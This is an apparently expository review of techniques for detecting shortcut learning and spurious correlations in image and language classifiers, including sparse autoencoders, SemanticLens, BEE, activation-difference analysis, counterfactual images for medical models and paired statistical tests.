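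*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's account of its own work, reports that most neurons in the version of CLIP it studied were easy to interpret. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". When the researchers added that text to a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled the model too. Three years later, Kauffmann and colleagues traced errors on trucks to CLIP's response to logos. Anyone who knew about the finance neuron in 2021 already had good reason to test models built on CLIP for sensitivity to text.

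Some other neurons pointed to social biases. One associated the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI expected such associations to persist whether or not someone fine-tuned the model.

CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no simple combination of neurons, such as those for "California" and "city", that represented it. They suspected that CLIP stored this information as a direction (a pattern of activation across many neurons) or in some more complicated form. Checking neurons one at a time would miss a shortcut stored in this way.

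### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so it is useful to search a model's activations for directions instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions by learning to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

Let x be the list of activations at one layer of the model. The autoencoder first computes a list of feature strengths f, which is usually many times longer than x:

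f = max(0, Wx + b)

It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training adjusts W, b, a and the directions to minimise the following loss over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

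For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: water (1, 0), bill (0, 1) and signature (0.6, 0.8). A photograph produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 3 × water + 4 × bill, or as 5 × signature. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for water and bill but only 0.5 for the signature, so training favours the signature. Neither neuron alone would reveal the signature, since the first also responds to water and the second to the bill.

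The method can fail on the same example. If the photograph has a lot of water, a large bill and no signature, the autoencoder will still tend to indicate a signature, because the penalty is based on the assumption that only a few patterns are present at a time. This assumption may be false for a given input.

### Labelling and scanning the features

Each feature in a newly trained dictionary is a direction with a number but no name. To label a feature, the auditor collects the inputs that activate it most, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. The auditor can check the label by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the feature.

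The examples that activate a feature most strongly can suggest the wrong label for it. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP neurons sometimes respond to different things at medium activation than at strong activation. If the top examples for a feature all show a hospital's letterhead, for instance, the auditor may label it "letterhead" even though it responds at medium strength to any text in capitals.

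To find the features behind one decision, the auditor estimates how much each contributed to the output score:

contribution of feature i ≈ fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how the score changes with each activation in x. If g is (2, 1) in the example, the signature contributes 5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 10. The auditor sorts the features by contribution, reads the labels of the highest ones and marks any that look irrelevant to the task. To test a marked feature, the auditor subtracts fᵢdᵢ from x, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the answer changes.

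This scan still needs an input that activates the feature. The auditor can avoid that requirement if x feeds directly into a linear classifier, which has one list of weights wₖ for each class k. One unit of feature i then adds dᵢ · wₖ to the score for class k, so the auditor can list every feature in the dictionary that favours "waterbird", including those that no test image contains. In earlier layers, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, so it can't be calculated from a single product.

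The dictionary depends on the text or images that the auditor used to train the autoencoder. If a pattern never occurred in them, the autoencoder probably won't have learned a direction for it. A public image collection will contain many waterbirds on water, but perhaps not the marking that one hospital puts on its scans. The search is therefore weakest for sampling-induced correlations.

### Probes as a cheaper alternative

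An auditor who already suspects a pattern can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the pattern is present. This requires labelled examples of the pattern but no autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on many classification tasks and found that simple probes matched classifiers built on autoencoder features. Other comparisons that year found the same. If the auditor only wants to know whether a model represents hospital markings, training an autoencoder is probably not worth the effort.

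Supporters of searching a model's components reply that a probe can only find what someone thought to look for. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing leaves the rest of the model unexamined, and that the unexamined part may contain other spurious concepts. The paper adds that a probe shows only that a model represents a concept, not that the model uses it.

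This is a good reply for shortcut audits, where the hardest part is often knowing what to test. But it doesn't show that autoencoders find most unknown shortcuts. To measure that, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, such as language models they have given a hidden objective.

### Searching a model by text

Reading the labels of thousands of features takes a long time. Dreyer and colleagues built SemanticLens so that an auditor can type in a concept and find the neurons that respond to it.

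For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. A second model of the CLIP type turns each crop into a representation, and their average becomes the neuron's entry in a searchable index. Thirty images per neuron were enough for stable results on ImageNet. Because models of this type represent text and images in the same space, the program can compare a typed word such as "watermark" with every neuron:

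match = similarity(word, neuron) − similarity(empty text, neuron)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. Subtracting a neuron's similarity to an empty text removes the similarity it would have with almost any description.

The index shows which concepts the model represents. To find which neurons matter for a decision, the researchers used concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that calculates how much relevance passes through each neuron.

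They first tried this on ResNet50v2, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over images. Earlier researchers had found such neurons more or less by chance.

SemanticLens also lists neurons that match none of the auditor's words. For the class "ox", a person who inspected these neurons found some that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear with oxen in ImageNet. The researchers did not need to guess these cues in advance, but someone had to look at the example images to recognise them.

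To test how the cues affect predictions, they generated images with cues but no ox. Images with a single cue (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart) almost always scored lower for "ox" than real ox images did. The AUC, here the probability that a real ox image scores higher than a generated one, was above 0.98. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions more than half the time. An auditor who tested the cues only one at a time might have dismissed them.

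The researchers then examined 26 other classes and found that the model used spurious or background concepts for all of them, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver".

### Rulers and red skin in a melanoma classifier

For their medical case, Dreyer and colleagues trained a network on ISIC 2019, a public benchmark, to classify skin photographs as melanoma or "other". They searched its neurons with a CLIP model trained on images of skin lesions.

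Their valid concepts came from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Their spurious concepts came from earlier studies and included hair, plasters, rulers and red skin. The search found neurons for several of these. Red skin and blue plasters were highly relevant to predictions of "other", while measurement scales were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

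The researchers tried two repairs. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, and separately retrained the network on images with artificially added artefacts. Both improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

However, removing the neurons barely reduced the network's sensitivity to artefacts. Adding a reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect. Other neurons presumably carried the same information, so an auditor can't assume that a text search has found every part of a shortcut.

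The direction of that error is also surprising, because the relevance scores had linked red skin to "other", so a red tint should have made the network more likely to label these images correctly. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin. The relevance scores alone would not have reliably predicted the tint's effect.

SemanticLens can also retrieve the images behind a spurious concept, but only from a collection the user already has. If the training data are closed, the auditor has to supply skin photographs that contain rulers or plasters. Without them, the example images for the neurons for these objects may be misleading. The labels also depend on the second model, CLIP. For example, CLIP responds to writing in images, so SemanticLens could label a neuron with a word that happens to appear in its example images.

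Some models are harder to search because their neurons are harder to understand. Dreyer and colleagues developed measures of how easily people can understand a neuron, and these correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74 in studies with more than 218 participants. By these measures, the neurons of vision transformers are generally harder to understand than those of ResNets. The researchers suggest also applying SemanticLens to sparse autoencoder features, which may help with transformers.

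### Reading concepts from a classifier's weights

SemanticLens needs images that activate each neuron. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that instead compares a classifier's weights directly with words to look for spurious correlations the classifier learned during fine-tuning.

BEE places a linear classifier on top of a foundation model M that can represent text in the same space as the classifier's inputs. Before training, BEE sets the weights wₖ for each class k to M's representation of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps predict the label, which may include things that merely appear alongside fire trucks.

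To find these, BEE takes a list of concepts, removes any that describe one of the classes, and scores each remaining concept c for each class:

score(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − minⱼ (wⱼ · M(c))

The second term is the concept's match with the class it matches least. For example, "firefighter" might have a match of 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with its least similar class, while "sky" has matches of 0.20 and 0.18. "Firefighter" then scores 0.25 and "sky" scores 0.02, so "firefighter" is the more suspicious cue. BEE sorts the scores and uses an automatic cut-off to choose which concepts to report.

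Unlike methods that look for patterns in a model's mistakes, BEE needs no example on which the shortcut fails. Păduraru and colleagues tested it on CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet. They used an image generator to produce 1,000 pictures for each prompt, checked them by hand, and compared predictions with and without a suspicious concept:

| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong class that BEE predicted | Share given that class |
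|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

Adding another object to the picture could by itself explain some of the fall in accuracy. The wrong answers are better evidence of a shortcut. The model labelled 93.4% of the pictures of peafowl and firefighters "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck.

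Networks that don't build on CLIP also did worse on these pictures. With firefighters present, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for ResNet-50 and to 81.5% for Swin-B, a transformer. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts probably come from ImageNet, where firefighters and fire trucks often appear together, but acknowledge they can't fully separate the dataset's influence from the foundation model's. Kauffmann and colleagues, by contrast, attributed the shortcuts they found mainly to the foundation models' training methods.

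BEE also worked on text. The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether notes on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset reported a medical finding. BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". In the training data, notes about sick patients tended to name the disease, while notes about healthy ones often said that an examination had shown nothing.

Adding "chest examination" to every note did not change the true labels, but the classifier correctly identified 2.1% more of the "no finding" notes and 2.2% fewer of the others. The average effect was small, but individual errors could be serious. For example, the classifier output "no finding" for a sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease.

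The researchers also removed all counterexamples from the Waterbirds training data, so that the background always matched the bird. A standard classifier was then 43.2% accurate on its worst group. Training it to ignore the concepts BEE had identified raised this to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen irrelevant concepts. BEE had therefore found concepts that affected accuracy without any counterexamples in the training data.

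BEE needs the fine-tuning data to train the classifier and to extract the list of concepts, so it is best suited to a developer who has fine-tuned a model and wants to know what it learned. But the score uses only the final weights and the representations of the words. An outside auditor with a linear classifier built on a public CLIP model could probably compute it for a list of ordinary words. Păduraru and colleagues did not test this, and it might fail if the developer had fine-tuned the whole network, because the weights and the word representations might no longer be in the same space.

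### Recovering the subject of the fine-tuning data

An auditor with a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can sometimes discover what the fine-tuning data were about without a list of suspected concepts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this using text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

They ran 10,000 random texts through both versions of a model and recorded the activations h in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each token position j, they calculated the average difference:

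δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

Because the texts were random, averaging mostly removes their individual content and leaves a constant shift caused by fine-tuning. To interpret this shift, the researchers inserted it into a simple prompt and looked at which words the model predicted. They also added a scaled-up copy to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests, and the answers moved towards the subject and style of the fine-tuning data.

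For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model from Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty". In this second case, the model's weights revealed something that reading the data would not. The words showed what the model had learned, but they didn't show that its data consisted of numbers.

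The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models based on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning had taught them false facts, bad advice, a secret word for a guessing game or, in the one case above, a love of cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required details:

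| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five questions to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to each model | 39% | 1% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that an explanation can reveal closed training data. The explanation usually gives the subject of the data rather than the details. Language models graded the results, although three different graders largely agreed.

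The method needs the weights of both versions, but the earlier version doesn't have to be from immediately before the narrow fine-tuning. For two models that had learned false facts, the researchers also compared the final version with a base model from before its general training as a chatbot, and the agent did about as well. An auditor could therefore use a published base model even if the developer kept the intermediate versions private.

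The more serious restriction is that the fine-tuning has to be narrow. Minder and colleagues suspect that when every document concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its error by always leaning towards that subject. To test this, they replaced the shift in the fine-tuned model with the corresponding activations from the original model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and better on unrelated text in two of them, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting.

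Mixing in other data removes most of the trace. Adding only 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. A developer could therefore hide the subject easily, or even by accident, although some models also learned the false facts less firmly when the other text was added.

Minder and colleagues also tested broader training. They compared three base models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. Results were intermediate for three image-and-text models fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, but an agent that saw only the activation differences still did better than one that could ask 50 questions.

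The method is therefore promising for a model that a hospital or company has fine-tuned on one kind of document, but much less so for general chat models. It also cannot reveal the pretraining corpus in the same way, because pretraining starts from random weights and there is no earlier language model to compare with.

### Information that a model encodes but may not use

Finding a suspicious pattern inside a model doesn't prove that its decisions depend on that pattern. Pathology provides a well-studied example. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a slide can carry visible signs of where it was made. Pathology foundation models turn small patches of these slides into representations, and others train classifiers on these representations to detect cancer.

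Edwin de Jong and colleagues examined ten pathology foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that a classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy from the representations of all but one of these models. The centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer.

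A cancer classifier could nevertheless ignore this information. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for the tissue and one for the hospital. A classifier that gives the hospital number a weight of zero doesn't depend on the hospital, even though a probe could read it perfectly. But if most of the cancer slides in the next user's training data come from one hospital, training may give that number a large weight, and the classifier would then use the hospital as a shortcut.

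De Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index to compare how strongly models encode biology and the medical centre. For each patch, it looks at the k patches with the most similar representations. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives the formula, which sums over all patches:

robustness index = neighbours of the same biological class / neighbours from the same centre

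If a patch has on average 15 neighbours of the same class and 20 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1.

The index measures what the representations encode. To see whether this information affected decisions, de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of cancer classifiers built on the models. The classifiers tended to confuse slides of different classes from the same centre, which is good evidence that they were using information about the centre.

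Newer models still have the problem. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the robustness index, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Standardising the stain colours and also correcting the representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

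The journal version appeared in June 2026. According to a chart caption reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the centre of most patches could still be recovered from every model's representations.

Developers can reduce how strongly a model encodes the centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores tending towards about 0.9. The models' ability to group patches by biological class changed comparatively little, so lowering the risk that a model uses the centre doesn't have to remove much biological information.

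An auditor with a particular cancer classifier can check it most directly by scanning the same tissue on different machines. If the diagnosis changes with the scanner, the classifier uses information about the scanner. Even if the diagnosis stays the same, the classifier may still depend on the stain or on something else that identifies the hospital, which would need a separate test.

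## Judging whether a dependency is a shortcut, and confirming it

A feature is spurious only in relation to a task, so no calculation on the model alone can show whether a dependency is a shortcut. Reliance on the scanner is clearly a fault in a cancer classifier, but other cases are often less obvious. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the dependency is a shortcut, and an experiment then has to confirm that the model uses the feature.

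### One feature, two tasks

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes earlier findings that systems meant to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let air out of the chest. Doctors insert a drain after recognising the condition, so a system that looks for drains will find patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

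Now suppose a hospital wants a program to find every X-ray that shows a drain, so that someone can check the tube's position. The drain is then what the program should look for. A single network could serve both purposes and produce the same heatmaps, so an auditor who saw only the heatmaps could not tell which use was faulty.

Even the label "pneumothorax" doesn't fully specify the task. A researcher searching an archive for past cases may accept a system that relies on chest drains, but a doctor in an emergency department would not. The auditor therefore needs to know who will use the output and how.

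### Markers and shoulders on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers the same way to find out what such classifiers had learned. The positive images were 408 X-rays from a GitHub collection, most of them cropped from figures in scientific articles, and the negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

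The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers checked two other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these other regions to assess COVID-19, so the researchers considered them suspicious.

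The researchers also generated *counterfactual* images, which show how an image could be changed to get a different prediction. They used CycleGAN, a method that trains networks to turn images from one collection into convincing examples of another, and back again. When it turned negative X-rays into positive ones, it made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently changed the side markers and the brightness of the image borders.

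CycleGAN learns how two collections of images differ without using the classifier, so its changes show only what a classifier *could* use. When the researchers ran the altered images through their classifiers, the predictions reliably switched to the new class. The changes therefore included most of what the classifiers relied on, but the researchers could not tell from this test how much the markers and the lungs each contributed.

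To isolate the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the pair they present, the swap raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none had a larger effect on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

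These results are strong evidence that the classifiers used markers and positioning, but they come from individual images, so they do not show how often a marker determines the prediction.

Medical knowledge may also help when people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. That comparison does not rule out other shortcuts, such as markers.

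### Asking dermatologists what changed

Heatmaps are less useful for skin photographs, where colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of attribution map on a skin classifier and learned little except that the classifier might focus on the lesion. They therefore generated counterfactual images and asked dermatologists to describe the differences.

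The researchers examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps whose developers had not published their training procedures, and the researchers extracted the weights from the apps' installation files. A third, ModelDerm, was trained partly on images that its developers never released. The study therefore resembles an outside audit with access to the weights but not to all the training data. The researchers took test images from two public collections. ISIC contains close-ups taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, and Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary photographs.

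The researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier and collection. The altered image had to look real and get a chosen score from the classifier, and a second pass through the generator had to restore something close to the original. An earlier version of the method gave this restoration requirement a weight of 100. The researchers lowered the weight to 3, and people could then see what had changed. This kind of audit can't reveal how a classifier responds to changes too slight for people to notice.

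The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Any flaw that the generator adds to every image appears in both versions, so comparing them with each other, instead of with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking that flaw for a cue.

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs without knowing which classifier they came from or which version it had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw. At first they used their own words, which the researchers later grouped into a list of standard terms. The 192 photographs and five classifiers produced 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

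The most common difference for every classifier was how dark the lesion was. The classifiers generally treated a darker lesion as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm did the opposite on the close-ups, a type of image absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. A pinker image made one classifier's predictions more benign and another's more malignant.

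### Features of doubtful relevance

The dermatologists could recognise these features, but medical knowledge did not always settle whether a classifier should use them:

| Feature | Reason to accept it | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | May indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma | Appear in no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma |
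| Redness | A pink rim around a lesion has been linked to melanoma | Irritated harmless growths can also be red |
| Hair | May indicate where on the body the lesion is | Not a sign that dermatologists are known to use |
| Skin grooves | May indicate location, age or sun exposure | Not a sign that dermatologists are known to use |
| Pink tint across the whole image | None given | Probably comes from lighting, the camera or image processing |

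Brown spots show why the intended use matters. For a layperson using the app, the spots may add useful information about risk. But a doctor who already considers the patient's age and sun exposure could count the same evidence twice.

DeGrave and colleagues averaged the two dermatologists' descriptions and did not report how often the two agreed. They did report how well each classifier agreed with each dermatologist on which image was more suspicious, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ModelDerm's kappa was negative on the close-ups. Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed best with the dermatologists even though other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier that agrees more with experts is not necessarily more accurate.

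A wrong answer doesn't prove there is a shortcut either. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons.

In other cases, the experts could see a change but not identify its cause. Darker background skin pushed all five classifiers towards "malignant", most noticeably one whose training images showed only light skin. The experts could not tell from the generated images whether the cause was skin tone or poor lighting. Either would be worrying, but a developer would need to know which one mattered before choosing new training images.

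Some cues may also be hard for any expert to describe. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task doctors find difficult, and that researchers have explained only part of this ability. Unlike some experiments on users, the dermatology study included no planted shortcut for the dermatologists to find, so it gives no estimate of how many shortcuts they missed.

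### A paired test

Once an expert has judged a feature irrelevant, the auditor can test whether the model depends on it. The auditor edits a set of images to add or remove only that feature, then compares the model's predictions for each image before and after the edit.

Suppose that an auditor inserts a logo into 400 photographs of trucks and gets these results:

| | Correct with logo | Wrong with logo |
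|---|---|---|
| Correct without logo | 286 | 34 |
| Wrong without logo | 10 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The logo turned 34 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. If it had no tendency to help or harm, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the auditor would expect about 22 of each. McNemar's test measures the departure from this:

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576 / 44 = 13.1

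Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 13.1 or more about three times in 10,000. If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated 80% and 74% as results from two separate sets of 400 photographs, the equivalent statistic would be only 4.1. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation in how hard the photographs are.

An auditor should record how the answer for each image changed, because McNemar's statistic cannot be calculated from the change in accuracy alone. A net loss of 18 correct answers, as in Kauffmann and colleagues' logo test on CLIP, gives a value of 18 if 18 answers became wrong and none became right, but only 3.3 if 58 became wrong and 40 became right.

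A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor also needs to run each version several times. Otherwise, ordinary variation could look like an effect of the edit. An auditor who tests many features should set a stricter threshold, because about one in 20 harmless features would exceed 3.84 by chance.

A large value means that the edit tends to harm the model's answers, though not necessarily because of the logo. The auditor can test whether the logo matters by inserting a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place, much as the COVID-19 researchers did with their random patches. If the meaningless patch does as much harm, the model may be reacting to the covered part of the truck or to the patch's sharp edges.

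### Edits that change too much

An image generator can mislead an auditor in a less visible way, by changing features that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this with a skin classifier whose training images contained no red dot in the corner. They added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The older version of their method changed the dot when it changed the prediction, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the dot.

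The generator learned to draw dots because part of its training rewarded "malignant" images for resembling real images the classifier had called malignant, and those images had dots. In the new version, the images only had to resemble real skin photographs of any kind, and the generator did not change the dot. Anyone who uses generated counterfactuals can run a similar check with a mark that the classifier has no reason to use.

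The researchers also tested one finding without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed amount and compared each classifier's predictions before and after. The effects of a pink tint matched those in the generated pairs. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in one classifier's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose colour because existing techniques could not reliably change most other features, such as pigment networks, one at a time. Their evidence for those features therefore depends more on the generator.

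Researchers can sometimes make the change before taking the photograph. DeGrave describes a study of a skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe, in which researchers compared the system's outputs before and after violet surgical ink was applied to the patient's skin. The system relied partly on the ink. A physical test like this avoids traces of digital editing, but the lighting and camera angle must be the same in both photographs.

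### Shortcut testing

A paired test is difficult when the suspect feature is a patient's age, because age affects much of an X-ray at once. Age is also related to many diseases, so its use by a model may be justified. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) counts the use of such an attribute as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Anyone applying this criterion has to decide how much improvement is considerable and which measure of fairness to use.

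Their method, shortcut testing, trains many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode the attribute. Each version has a shared network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. Each training step changes the shared weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + s∇L_age)

Here L_disease and L_age are the errors on the two tasks, and η is the step size. A positive s trains the shared network to encode age more strongly, while a negative s trains it to discard age information. With s = 0, the network learns only the disease task.

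Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, five for each of 25 values of s. To measure how strongly each network encoded age, they froze it and trained a simple predictor of age on its internal representation. The predictor's average error was 11.9 years for an ordinary model of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

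They then measured how much the disease model's true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. If the versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. The table shows the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, with signs adjusted so that a positive value always indicates a shortcut:

| Disease and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
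|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, larger age gap created on purpose | 0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, ages balanced | −0.116 | 0.218 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 0.177 | 0.075 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for the method. The researchers strengthened a spurious correlation by discarding selected patients, and the test gave a much stronger signal. When they removed the correlation, the signal disappeared.

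Measuring only how well the models encoded age would have been misleading. Among models that encoded it about equally well, the average disparity per decade of life was 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the larger gap.

The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model performed unequally by age, but Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between this inequality and the model's encoding of age. They suggest that other causes, such as differences in how the condition looks, may explain the inequality. However, the correlation was 0.177, not much smaller than the 0.224 they count as a shortcut for effusion, so this is weak evidence that the acne model has no shortcut.

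Shortcut testing needs the training images, the attribute of each patient and enough computing power to train the model many times, so an outside auditor who has only the finished model cannot use it. The results apply to a training procedure, not to one particular model, and they do not measure how much harm the shortcut causes. A hospital that fine-tunes a foundation model on its own scans could use the method without the foundation model's original training data. Brown and colleagues started from a pretrained image network and varied only the later training.

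### Test sets from other sources

Developers often test a model on data from elsewhere, which is called an out-of-distribution test. This can be useful, as the fall in performance on the Spanish X-rays shows. But a model that relies on shortcuts can still pass if the new data contain the same spurious correlations.

DeGrave and colleagues found that their X-ray datasets shared some differences in how patients were positioned. In images from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier can use it at both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease, even though half of it remained in the external test.

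*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in language models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One known shortcut is to choose the first name in the passage when a question begins with "Who". Another is to choose words near those that also appear in the question.

The researchers measured how much ten models trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, relied on five such shortcuts. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not, and calculated how far each model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the models' scores on five outside test sets. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical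 and around 0 if they are unrelated.

They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts:

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking when used as a test (τ) | Average fall in accuracy without shortcuts when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | just under 0.8 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (held-out questions) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
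| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Scores on NaturalQuestions and SearchQA gave almost no indication of which models relied least on shortcuts. Scores on an ordinary SQuAD test were a much better indicator. The top-scoring model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

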